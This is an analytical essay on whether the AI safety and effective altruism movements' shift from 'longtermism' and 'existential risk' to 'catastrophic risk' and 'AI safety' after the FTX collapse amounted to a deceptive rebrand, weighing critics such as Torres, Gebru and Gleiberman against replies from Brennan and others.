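# The charge that AI safety's change of vocabulary after FTX was a rebrand

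## The words, the collapse of FTX and what the charge says

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the biggest funders of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and pursue the ways of doing the most good. Since then, many people and organisations that work on extreme dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) have spoken less of "longtermism" and "existential risk" and more of "catastrophic risk" and "AI safety". Critics say this was a rebrand that kept the old ideas under a cleaner name. Judging that charge requires care with the terms, because they overlap in meaning but are not synonyms.

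### The vocabulary

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. The second half of the definition includes outcomes that people would survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, founder of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the phrase.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large or global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. The older full term, "global catastrophic risk", was in use long before FTX existed. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) gathered 25 experts to write on dangers including nuclear war, terrorism, global warming and "general artificial intelligence". Baum (2009), reviewing the book, gives the editors' threshold as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage.

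If a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, it would pass the threshold of 10 million deaths eighty times over. Yet more than seven billion people would remain, and if they rebuilt, humanity would have suffered a catastrophe without losing its future. The pandemic would be an existential catastrophe only if it led to something worse, such as a collapse from which the survivors never recovered. Existential risks are therefore a subset of catastrophic ones, and *Global catastrophic risks*, BrownHairedEevee's entry in the effective altruists' own wiki, also classifies them this way. Someone who says "catastrophic risk" while thinking of extinction says nothing false, but a listener who pictures a very bad influenza year can't tell that the speaker means extinction.

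American law defines "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" separately. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law in December 2022, weeks after FTX failed, as part of a defence bill. Its definitions, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*), limit "existential risk" to outcomes that would result in human extinction, which is narrower than the philosophers' usage. "Global catastrophic risk" covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress listed examples for both terms together, from pandemics and supervolcanoes to threats from emerging technologies, and ordered a federal assessment of global catastrophic risk.

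Longtermism is a moral view, and a person can worry about any of these dangers without holding it. The news site Vice quotes the definition in *What We Owe the Future*, by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill: "positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time". The strong form of the view makes this the most important priority. Counting future lives can change which efforts rank highest. If a trillion people will live in the future provided humanity survives, cutting the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves about a billion lives in expectation, more than preventing the 800-million-death pandemic. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the same cut saves eight million, a hundredth of what preventing the pandemic would save.

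Extinction would kill everyone now alive, which is reason enough to fear it. So a campaigner who stops saying "longtermism" may have dropped a premise that the case for action never needed. Or the campaigner may still be using that premise to set priorities without telling the audience. Much of the dispute over the new vocabulary is about which of these is happening.

Effective altruism is older and broader than longtermism. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when MacAskill and another Oxford philosopher, Toby Ord, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. The early causes were global poverty and factory farming, and some effective altruists never accepted the later focus on the far future. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile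 essay in *Radical Philosophy*, cites Peter Singer, whose ethics inspired the movement. Singer doubts that the present is a uniquely important moment and holds that helping people out of poverty is about as likely as anything else to change the course of history for the better.

AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems. Critics and supporters dispute whether the name covers harms that AI does today or mainly extreme future ones. Research on present harms such as bias, labour exploitation and surveillance is usually called "AI ethics". Nolan and Forlini report that many effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that many chose safety work because they believed advanced AI has a good chance of destroying humanity unless someone finds a way to keep it obedient to human instructions and values. To them "AI safety" can mean preventing extinction, while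 a newcomer might take it to mean stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice.

### Bankman-Fried, the Future Fund and the fraud

MacAskill met Bankman-Fried in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and advised him to "earn to give", meaning to take highly paid work and donate the proceeds. Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street, then founded his own trading firm, Alameda Research, and in 2019 he founded FTX.

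In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund (2022) announced that it would fund work to "improve humanity's long-term prospects". It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. Nick Beckstead led its team of four, which included MacAskill. Much of the money went to the movement's own institutions. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* reports $14 million committed to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill co-founded, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised.

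The fund's announcement page contained both the supposedly old words and the supposedly new ones, months before the scandal. The fund's staff listed "the safe development of artificial intelligence" and "reducing catastrophic biorisk" among their interests. When a reader asked in the comments how economic growth compared with work on a specific existential risk, the staff replied that they were more interested in "neglected existential risks, such as AI and bio", and that their growth projects were good "from a longtermist POV". Finding "catastrophic" or "safe" in a document from 2023 is therefore not enough to prove a rebrand. The evidence has to show a change in how often people used each word, and with which audiences.

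That summer MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, which became a best-seller. The *New Yorker* profiled him, he appeared on *The Daily Show*, and Elon Musk endorsed the book. Longtermism was already influential in Silicon Valley and at elite universities, but most people who now heard the word were hearing it for the first time, and within months they heard it again in the news about FTX.

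The Future Fund's whole team resigned during the collapse. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022), Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that funded their grants, and that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in 2024 a federal judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit over $11 billion. He stole more than $8 billion from FTX's customers and defrauded its investors and Alameda's lenders, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, ABC News reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried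 loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

### Why the scandal reached the words

The crimes at FTX hurt the reputation of the causes its donations supported, partly because the fund had described its purpose in longtermist language and had the best-known longtermist on its staff. The Week's *What crypto's collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism* quoted a verdict of "effective altruism in crisis".

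Other writers blamed the doctrine itself. Vice wrote that effective altruism recommends becoming as rich and powerful as possible to do good. This is a poor definition of a movement that began with a pledge to give money away, but it resembled Bankman-Fried, and for a while people found it hard to separate him from the movement. Vice also argued that longtermism had led him and his circle to take reckless bets, since an enormous future payoff can seem to justify almost any present risk. MacAskill rejected this reading, writing that the community had stressed honesty and common-sense moral limits for years, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' funds, he had not listened.

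The term "existential risk" also became a joke at the movement's expense. The economist Tyler Cowen observed that hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, and he doubted their ability to foresee larger ones. Vice quoted him and judged longtermism an existential risk to effective altruism.

That month Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, asked Bankman-Fried in private messages whether "the ethics stuff" was mostly a front. He said yes, a lot of it was, though not all, and that he had needed to be good at talking about ethics because reputations are made of such talk. He was speaking for himself, so the messages are not evidence about anyone else's sincerity. Still, people who had just read them had some reason to be wary when his former beneficiaries began describing their work in different terms.

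### Four claims in one

The rebrand charge bundles together four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. The words changed. Dated documents can settle this, so long as they compare like with like: the same organisation, or the same sort of audience, before and after November 2022.
2. Reputation was the reason. Timing is weak evidence here, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the same month in which FTX failed. A sudden public appetite for news about AI would have pushed many people towards plainer talk about AI, scandal or no scandal. What people said about their reasons when they chose the words is worth more.
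3. Beliefs, people and money stayed the same. These can come apart. FTX's money plainly did not stay, since the Future Fund stopped paying its grants. The claim has to be about the donors, staff and aims that remained, and *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, written after the collapse, does describe the movement as still well funded and well placed to repair its reputation.
4. The new words misled the audience. For this to hold, somebody must have come away with a false belief about what the speaker thinks or wants, and the belief must have mattered to some decision, such as a vote, a donation or a choice of job.

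The first three can be true while the fourth is false. A research institute might drop "existential" from its name because donors now associate the word with Bankman-Fried. It might keep its director, funder and research agenda, and still say in the first line of its website that it studies how AI might cause human extinction. The institute would have rebranded in the ordinary commercial sense, as a company does when it renames itself after a scandal, without deceiving anyone.

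Suppose a lobbyist asks a legislator for money to prevent "catastrophic" pandemics. The legislator thinks of a disease that kills a tenth of humanity and agrees. The lobbyist means to spend the money only on the much rarer pathogens that could kill everyone, and knows the legislator has not understood this. Every word was accurate, but the lobbyist has still deceived the legislator about what the money will buy. This is strategic ambiguity, the use of a phrase that outsiders and insiders understand differently, to the speaker's advantage. It doesn't require a scandal or a change of vocabulary, because the lobbyist could have said "catastrophic" all along.

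It is easy to use the word "rebrand" for both of these cases without distinguishing them. A critic who documents a change of wording, a motive of embarrassment and an unchanged payroll has shown what the institute did. To show that anyone did what the lobbyist did, the critic must also say who the audience was and what it wrongly believed. The answer may differ between audiences, since a phrase that is clear to a specialist can mislead a member of parliament.

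### Accusations that resemble it

Some remarks quoted as the rebrand charge make a different accusation. One is that longtermism was itself a brand, an attractive new name for older and stranger concerns. That renaming came before FTX fell, so even if the accusation is correct, it shows only that the movement had already relabelled itself once. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, by the philosopher Émile P. Torres, closes a series with the subtitle "New Names, Old Ideas". The subtitle is easy to mistake for the rebrand charge, but the old ideas in that series are those of eugenics, and longtermism is one of the new names.

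Another accusation is that "safety" serves as cover for building powerful AI. The DAIR Institute's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents a paper in which Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the institute's founder, argue that the movement to build artificial general intelligence harms marginalised groups while using the language of safety "to evade accountability". This accusation is aimed at the people building the technology, whereas many of those accused of rebranding want to slow it down. It also doesn't depend on FTX, and would apply equally to a company that had talked about safety from the start.

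Another complaint is that people hide their ties to effective altruism. Their motive to do so has, if anything, grown. In September 2026 the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", one of several attacks by Trump administration officials that Nolan and Forlini describe. But this complaint concerns affiliation rather than vocabulary, and the evidence for it is in job histories and grant records. People can hide or disclose a past at the Centre for Effective Altruism whether they warn of human extinction or only of "catastrophic risk".

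## Torres and Gebru: old ideas under new names

In September 2022, two months before FTX fell, Émile P. Torres accused longtermists of selling a cleaned-up version of their views. Torres, who had belonged to the movement for years before turning against it, made the charge in *Selling "longtermism"* (2022), which the online magazine Salon published while MacAskill was promoting *What We Owe the Future*. Torres warned readers to be as sceptical of longtermists' self-promotion as of Gwyneth Paltrow's company Goop when it sells a spray to "banish psychic vampires". Bankman-Fried appears in the article only as a crypto billionaire who pays for the cause.

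### MacAskill's choice of a definition

Most of Torres's evidence came from what effective altruists had written to one another on their public forum. MacAskill recalled there that around 2011 the early members had begun to see "the importance of good marketing". They voted for the name "effective altruism" over candidates including "Effective Utilitarian Community" and "Big Visions Network".

Torres's best example is a 2019 post in which MacAskill considered two meanings for "longtermism". The weaker was a particular concern that the long-run future goes well, and the stronger was that the long-run future should be our greatest concern. MacAskill had first used the word for the stronger view, which, Torres reports, he found more sympathetic and thought "probably right". He now preferred the weaker definition. It appealed to the wider public, including policymakers and business leaders, and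 he wrote that "we'd achieve most of what we want to achieve" if people came to see the long-run future as one important priority among others.

This is good evidence of motive because MacAskill gave his reason when he made the choice. He planned to promote a weaker claim than the one he believed, partly because the weaker claim was popular.

Torres leaves out what happened to the stronger view. MacAskill named it "strong longtermism" in the same post. By late 2021 he had settled on the definition of longtermism that appears in his book, and the definition of strong longtermism differed only in having "*the* key moral priority" in place of "*a* key moral priority". He and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves defended the strong version in an academic paper. It was therefore public, though people who first saw MacAskill on *The Daily Show* had little reason to look for it.

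MacAskill also had reasons other than popularity. He thought that even supporters of the stronger view found it unintuitive, and he pointed out that environmentalism and feminism had succeeded by claiming that something matters, without claiming that nothing matters more. When readers suggested softening the definition further, so that future people need only matter to some degree, he resisted. Economists often discount future welfare by about 1.5% a year, and at that rate a life a thousand years from now counts for about one three-millionth of a life today. MacAskill wanted a definition that would exclude an economist who held that view. But he said he would be most inclined to change his mind if the softer version won over many more people.

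The post also explains why he proposed the word in 2017, five years before FTX failed. People with these views had usually said they were interested in reducing existential risk. He found that phrase cumbersome and negative, and the public tended to think it meant only extinction. He proposed the new word partly to attract people.

### What the book left out

Torres also objected to an omission in *What We Owe the Future*. Longtermists have long discussed digital people, conscious minds that would live in computer simulations. In 2021, MacAskill and Greaves wrote that the Milky Way alone might hold some 10^45 of them. MacAskill's book mentions digital minds only as possible workers and researchers who could keep technological progress going.

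If 10^45 people might one day live, then cutting the probability of extinction by one part in 10^24, far too little to measure, saves 10^21 lives in expectation, more than a hundred billion times the number of people alive today. Readers who never see the 10^45 figure can accept the book's modest conclusion without realizing that the same reasoning might support far stronger ones.

A reader on Reddit asked MacAskill about this, saying that most people would find the subject "too crazy-weird". He replied that he had "really wanted to discuss this in the book" but had run out of space, and he linked to a paper on digital minds that Bostrom had co-written. Torres suggests, as a guess, that the real reason was fear of putting people off. That may be right, but linking to the paper on a public forum suggests that MacAskill wasn't trying to hide the subject. Torres also speculates about Toby Ord's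 estimate that humanity has a one-in-six chance of suffering an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Torres thinks Ord picked the odds of Russian roulette because they are memorable, and alarming enough to attract money without making the cause look hopeless, but offers no statement by Ord to support this.

The story about "earning to give", the advice that Bankman-Fried had followed, has better support. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, put this advice first when it launched, and MacAskill later wrote that it had done so "as a marketing strategy". Many people were repelled by the idea of working for harmful companies to donate the pay, and he came to think that making the advice so prominent might have been a mistake. This is a case of effective altruists changing their public message after it hurt their reputation. But MacAskill also said that 80,000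 Hours *used to* believe a large share of people should earn to give for the long term, so its beliefs had changed along with its message.

### Gebru on the word "safety"

Timnit Gebru wrote about a different term, "AI safety". In November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, Wired published Gebru's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, which blames the movement's influence on AI research for a race to build harmful systems. "Brand" in that title means a variety, as in a brand of politics. Gebru was attacking what effective altruists meant by "AI safety", which was already in use when FTX failed, as was the wording of the Future Fund's announcement.

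Gebru explained the objection at length in 2023, in a public conversation with Torres that Truthdig, a left-wing news site, printed as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* She said that more than ten years earlier, an acquaintance had come back from an effective altruism conference, where the investor Peter Thiel gave the keynote, and told her that working on AI was the most important thing anyone could do. The acquaintance's reason was that even a minuscule chance of a machine wiping out humanity outweighs everything else once you count all the people who might live in the future. Gebru thought this was ridiculous but could ignore it, because its believers were on the fringe of her field. By 2023 they were financing and founding the field's leading companies. She said that most of the money behind Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, came from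 Bankman-Fried.

She complained about whose safety the word covers. While companies warned of an all-powerful machine, she said, they were taking artists' work without consent and relying on Kenyan workers who had been traumatised by filtering ChatGPT's output. She wanted existing regulators to deal with these practices as they would any other corporate conduct. She said that when CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, about her concerns, he called them minuscule compared with his. If a speaker says "AI safety" with a runaway superintelligence in mind and a legislator thinks of a man arrested because of a faulty face match, the legislator has misunderstood as badly as the one whom the lobbyist asked for pandemic money.

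Gebru and Torres published the academic version in the journal First Monday in April 2024. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society has republished, they complain that talk of safety serves to evade accountability. They also make an engineering argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Engineers can test a system built for a specific application because they know what it is supposed to do and under what conditions. They can check, for example, whether a train's brakes stop the train within the required distance. Nobody has defined AGI in that way, so nobody can properly test it for safety, and outsiders can't check a company's promise of "safe AGI". This would be a serious fault in the phrase even if everyone who used it were sincere.

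The paper appeared in a special issue on the power to shape how people talk about AI. The issue also included papers on the epistemic culture of AI safety and on how to debunk robot rights, according to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a Tech Policy Press podcast on which Torres was a guest.

### Seven names for one movement

The acronym TESCREAL, which dates from the drafting of that paper, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings radically, and Torres told Truthdig's audience that the other six movements grew out of that aim or are related to it. Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism, around 1990. Singularitarians expect an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses us, and cosmists hope to spread through space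 and re-engineer it. Rationalists try to perfect their reasoning, effective altruists apply the same habits of reasoning to morality, and longtermism combines these themes in a single account of what the future should be.

Nick Bostrom is Torres and Gebru's favourite example. He is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s and anticipates the singularity, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres found that describing him accurately meant listing nearly every item in the acronym, so the acronym saved repeating the list each time. Torres also traces transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenicists. Gebru said that this link had been her main interest in the project and that she was surprised by how direct it was.

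On this history, the names changed while the people and the goal stayed the same. Torres remarked that there were "longtermists before the word existed", and was one of them. A new name is therefore poor evidence of a new view. Someone who had watched the same circle call itself Extropian, then transhumanist, then longtermist would have little reason to think its views had changed because it now talks about catastrophic risk.

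Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one organisation in five has given up longtermism since 2022, and that nine in ten of those have dropped the word. If nine in ten of the organisations that still believe in longtermism have also dropped the word, because donors dislike it, then dropping it is no evidence of a change of mind, and the chance that an organisation without the word has changed its mind is still one in five. If only three in ten of the believers have dropped it, that chance rises to about 43%. The evidence in Salon about marketing makes the first scenario plausible, since it shows that the movement pays close attention to how its words sound.

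But in that first scenario the new wording isn't evidence of bad faith either. Anyone who started out thinking that four in five organisations were unreformed should still think so. To show that a particular organisation is hiding something, a critic needs evidence other than its vocabulary.

### Torres in 2025 and 2026

Torres supplied evidence of that kind in October 2025 in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a Truthdig review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Rationalist community, wrote the book with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence, it will kill everyone on Earth. Torres accuses them of hiding a transhumanist programme behind concern about "AI safety".

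The argument depends on what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by "humanity" and "extinction". Suppose that people create conscious digital successors, and that the last biological human dies some centuries later. Most readers would say that humanity had gone extinct. According to Torres, Yudkowsky and Soares would disagree, because they count such descendants as part of humanity. Torres calls the death of our species "terminal extinction" and its death without successors "final extinction", and argues that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about preventing final extinction.

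Torres backs this up with Yudkowsky's remarks. Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't worried about being replaced by a better organism, but that he was worried the replacement "won't be better". In another exchange he said he would give up all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to bring about superintelligences that cared for each other and enjoyed life, though he insisted that we don't face that choice. In 2024 his institute stated in a footnote to a report that failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday "would be tragic". Torres contrasts this with a line in the book, "Humanity could still decide not to build it", which a casual reader could take as a plea never to build it.

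This comes closer to showing deception than anything else Torres and Gebru have written on the subject, because it identifies an audience and a false belief that could affect a decision. A reader who, like Torres, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence might support Yudkowsky and Soares without realising that they hope to build it eventually.

Torres overstates the case in places. The review says the two authors want superintelligence as quickly as possible, but the footnote says "someday" and adds that humanity should build such systems only once it knows how to do so safely. The incriminating remarks also come from public conversations and a published report, so the two authors were at most selective about what they told which readers. Nobody changed their wording because of FTX, and Yudkowsky had been warning since the early 2000s that AI might destroy humanity.

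In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, published in September, Torres (2026) returns to the movement's money. Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" on the ground that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the very first effective altruists, and predicts that its flotation will bring the movement billions of dollars. Torres also revisits Bankman-Fried and adds to the old complaint about marketing. MacAskill told viewers of *The Daily Show* that he gave away half his income but, Torres writes, did not tell them that his wealthy backers had provided a budget of up to $10 million to promote his book. Torres attributes the figure to a whistleblower at a public relations firm. If that is right, MacAskill projected a more modest image than the campaign behind him warranted, but this has no bearing on whether he, or anyone at Anthropic, says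 "safety" to avoid saying "longtermism".

### Whether either of them made the charge

The claim that people replaced "longtermism" with "catastrophic risk" or "AI safety" because of FTX does not appear in the Salon article, the 2023 conversation, or the review of Yudkowsky and Soares. The conversation would have been a natural place to make it, since it took place within a year of the collapse and Gebru herself brought up Bankman-Fried. But when she described how the movement flatters billionaires, she said it invites them to save humanity from "some sort of global catastrophic risk", and did not suggest that the phrase was new or a euphemism. Truthdig's publisher had introduced Torres at the start of the event as a scholar of "global catastrophic risks".

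Readers can still easily come away with the charge. In 2022 Torres urged them to peek "under the hood" of longtermism. By June 2023 Truthdig was introducing an article by Torres with the same advice about anyone who speaks of the "existential risk" from AGI, and by 2025 the supposed cover was "AI safety". Read in order, these pieces describe a movement that always has a presentable word for an unpresentable goal. The order of the words roughly matches the change of vocabulary after FTX, so the charge is implied. But Torres never identifies an organisation or a person who used one word before November 2022 and the other afterwards, or offers any sign that the scandal was the reason.

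### Replies to the bundle

Ozy Brennan argues in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, that the seven beliefs don't come as a package. If they do, someone who warns about AI and never mentions longtermism is probably keeping quiet about believing in it, but if Brennan is right, that person may just not be a longtermist.

Brennan grants that the acronym is useful to outsiders. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that AI will do much to determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars, though Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely and Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it will be responsible for deaths. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and the right to criticise rulers. "Liberal democracy" fairly describes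 what the parties share, but it would be a mistake to infer a Republican's views on tax from a Democrat's. Brennan says Torres makes the same mistake about the ideologies in the acronym, since plenty of effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism.

Brennan is less convincing on marketing. The essay lists the activities that Torres finds sinister, such as fundraising, advising people on how to talk to journalists and avoiding needless controversy, and comments that "All social movements do these things." That is true, and Torres's article is weakest where it treats such advice as a scandal in itself. But MacAskill's definition raises a more specific worry, that someone won support for a moderate claim while believing an extreme one. Other movements may do that too, but supporters would still have reason to object.

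Brennan also contends that the real disagreement is about facts. People who think AI might drive us extinct in thirty years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change, whatever either group thinks about the far future. That would make "AI safety" the more accurate description of what motivates the defenders of the new vocabulary, which helps their case considerably. But Brennan's own example complicates this defence. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. On that figure, Brennan writes, someone who isn't a longtermist should perhaps give climate change slightly more priority, while a longtermist should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for one because they think other threats are bigger. Still, the philosophy evidently affects how much a person is willing to sacrifice,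 and a voter might want to know about it.

Brennan replies that longtermist philosophers generally regard arguments from enormous future populations and tiny probabilities as paradoxes to be solved. Hardly anyone has rearranged their life around a one-in-a-billion chance of dangerous AI. The people who work on the problem mostly expect powerful AI well before 2100 and think the danger is considerable. That is a fair answer to the suspicion that concern for 10^45 digital people secretly motivates all their work, but it doesn't explain why a popular book on the long-term future would leave those people out.

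James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, objected from the political left. In their 2023 essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they share some of the critics' complaints about these philosophies and about Silicon Valley's elites. But they reject the idea of a single reactionary bundle promoted by a cabal of the rich, which they consider a conspiracy theory, and they want a left-wing futurism that keeps what is worthwhile in these philosophies. They were still making the case in July 2025, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* The existence of transhumanists who oppose the billionaires is a small piece of evidence that transhumanism, the "T" in TESCREAL, doesn't entail reactionary politics.

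But "conspiracy theory" is too strong for much of what Torres and Gebru say. Bostrom's membership in several of these circles is documented, and people who attend the same conferences can end up with similar opinions without conspiring. The argument is weaker when applied to a junior researcher who may fit only one letter of TESCREAL than to Bostrom, who fits almost all of them.

### Could a change of wording ever count as sincere?

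An argument that treats every new label as a disguise risks being impossible to refute, because it counts an organisation as longtermist whether it keeps saying "longtermism" or stops, which is taken as hiding. Torres comes close to this in the Salon article by quoting the philosopher Simon Knutsson, who says that some people in effective altruism and existential risk seem "willing to say whatever will achieve their goals". Taken literally, that would be a reason to disbelieve those people even if they explicitly renounced longtermism.

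80,000 Hours changed its message about earning to give partly because the old message was unpopular and partly because it had stopped believing some or all of it. Torres presents the episode as brand damage and doesn't mention the change of belief, although the passage Torres quotes does. A critic who reads mixed motives this way will have trouble recognising when a change of message is sincere.

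Yet Torres's history shows that people can leave the bundle and be believed. Torres left after reading scholars who weren't white men, finding the population ethics behind longtermism weaker than expected, and learning how often utopian movements had turned violent. People believe Torres is no longer a longtermist because Torres openly rejected the premises and has argued against them ever since. An organisation could similarly say which longtermist claims it no longer accepts and stop funding the work that depended on them. Or it could support a permanent ban on superintelligence, and so give up the digital paradise that, on Torres's account, the bundle is meant to reach.

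All these tests are for people who were once longtermists. They don't work for someone who came to AI safety in 2023 out of fear for their own children, has never thought about digital minds, and says "catastrophic risk" because it describes what they fear. The bundle argument can include this person only by assuming that they hold the other beliefs in the bundle too, an assumption Brennan disputes.

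## Scholars who study the movement's public and internal language

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading what effective altruists wrote to one another online and comparing it with what they told the public. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), she concluded that AI risk had been central to the movement from the start, while its public messaging focused on global poverty. She drew on thousands of documents, whereas Torres had made a similar case in Salon from a few forum posts.

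### Gleiberman's documents and concepts

Gleiberman collected more than 12,000 documents and analysed 4,836 of them. About a quarter came from three forums: the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong, and Felicifia, a utilitarian forum defunct since 2014. The rest included web pages, tax forms and grant announcements from more than 233 organisations, and the blogs of about 90 leading figures. She used web archives to recover deleted pages and track changes in mission statements, and she traced grants from the movement's funders.

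She interviewed nobody because the Centre for Effective Altruism advises members to seek its coaching before they talk to journalists or researchers, and she expected members to be more candid with one another. She also stayed out of private channels. Her collection ended in February 2023, three months after FTX went bankrupt, so she could say very little about what happened to the vocabulary afterwards.

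Her central concept is strategic ambiguity. Listeners approve of phrases such as "doing good" and "the world's most pressing problems" because they supply the meaning themselves. A newcomer who has read about malaria nets takes "pressing problems" to mean poverty and disease, while a committed member thinks of AI and engineered pandemics. If the newcomer later complains, the member can truthfully say that nobody promised to work on poverty.

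Gleiberman also describes how a shared word can lead people from one cause to the other. A student accepts that a child in Malawi matters as much as a child next door, and gives to a malaria charity. Later someone suggests that a child born in the year 2500 matters just as much. Far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so the student decides that preventing extinction would help the most people, and takes up AI as a cause. The student has applied "impartiality" both times, first to distance and then to time. Gleiberman calls this a "credibility bridge" and regards crossing it as closer to indoctrination than to learning. That seems too harsh, since the student can examine and reject each step. The better complaint is that some recruiters didn't say where the argument led.

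The Centre for Effective Altruism described recruitment as a "funnel", a term borrowed from marketing. A large audience entered at the top, and a few people passed through the stages of follower, participant and contributor to join the core. Early outreach targeted the top of the funnel and emphasized poverty. By 2018 the Centre was focusing on turning contributors into core members who would work full-time on the movement's priorities. The movement's 2017 member survey found that newcomers typically put poverty first and later became interested in other causes, with AI gaining appeal as they learned more.

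### Keeping AI out of public view

Some of Gleiberman's evidence is about personal connections. Toby Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's institute in 2007 when he had the idea for Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped design its first logo. Nick Beckstead, who later headed the Future Fund, co-founded Giving What We Can's first American chapter in 2010. He talked to the press about poverty while writing a thesis on the far future.

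MacAskill wrote approvingly in 2012 that new effective altruists tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and were often persuaded to care about existential risk. Ten years later, promoting *What We Owe the Future*, he wrote that the thought of helping unknown future people had "initially left me cold". Both statements can be true, but he had been recommending work on existential risk for a decade by the time his readers heard about this change of heart.

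The more damaging statements are about what to tell outsiders. In 2011 a high-school student asked on Felicifia why the organisation that became 80,000 Hours always talked about "lives saved". A leader of Giving What We Can, writing as Utilitymonster, replied that this was exactly right and that the organisation should use such language "with their public face" and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", the insiders' abbreviation for existential risk. If an excellent opportunity to reduce that risk came up, the organisation could direct resources to it.

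Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only because it drew people into "the actual plot". In 2015 he argued that only sending money to Africa could be the movement's public face, and that "putting AI in there is just shooting yourself in the foot". The blogger Scott Alexander, a much-admired figure in the movement, wrote that year that even people who, like him, supported AI risk charities agreed "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". In 2018 Jonas Vollmer explained that his group, Raising for Effective Giving, prioritized the long-term future, but "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

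These statements fit awkwardly with the rebrand charge. Critics usually treat "AI safety" as the presentable phrase and "longtermism" as the embarrassing one. But between 2011 and 2018 these insiders thought AI was the embarrassing part, and they hid it by talking publicly about malaria nets. An organisation that began talking openly about AI safety after 2022 was disclosing a subject that insiders had once kept from the public. A critic could answer that AI had become respectable by then and longtermism had not, so the movement was still promoting whatever was popular. That is an argument about how the movement presents itself, and it doesn't show that "AI safety" was a new name for something secret.

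Other members objected to the practice at the time. Ozy Brennan, who would later defend the movement's marketing against Torres, told effective altruists in 2017 to say which cause they thought best. Brennan complained that people who gave only to Yudkowsky's institute were writing introductory articles full of examples about poverty. Jan Kulveit, who ran a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, thought the leaders had sound reasons for focusing on the far future, but he was uneasy that their communication was "somewhat resembling a conspiracy or a church", with easily digestible ideas on the outside and very different ones further in.

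Gleiberman also quotes members who disagreed about whether anyone had been fooled. Sam Hilton, a community organiser, reported in 2020 that people had complained of a "bait-and-switch". But a forum user called Jeremy, who had come for the poverty charities and took several years to accept longtermism, wrote that he "never felt duped".

### An earlier change of name

The rebrand that Gleiberman describes began about twenty years before FTX failed. She calls longtermism a new name for an agenda that transhumanists had developed by the early 2000s, and she traces the agenda's history in a companion paper, *Effective Altruism: Doing transhumanism better* (2023). The Extropians of the 1980s and 1990s were mostly libertarians who wanted to speed up new technology. By the late 1990s, Bostrom and others found the Extropians' reputation a liability and set up more respectable organisations.

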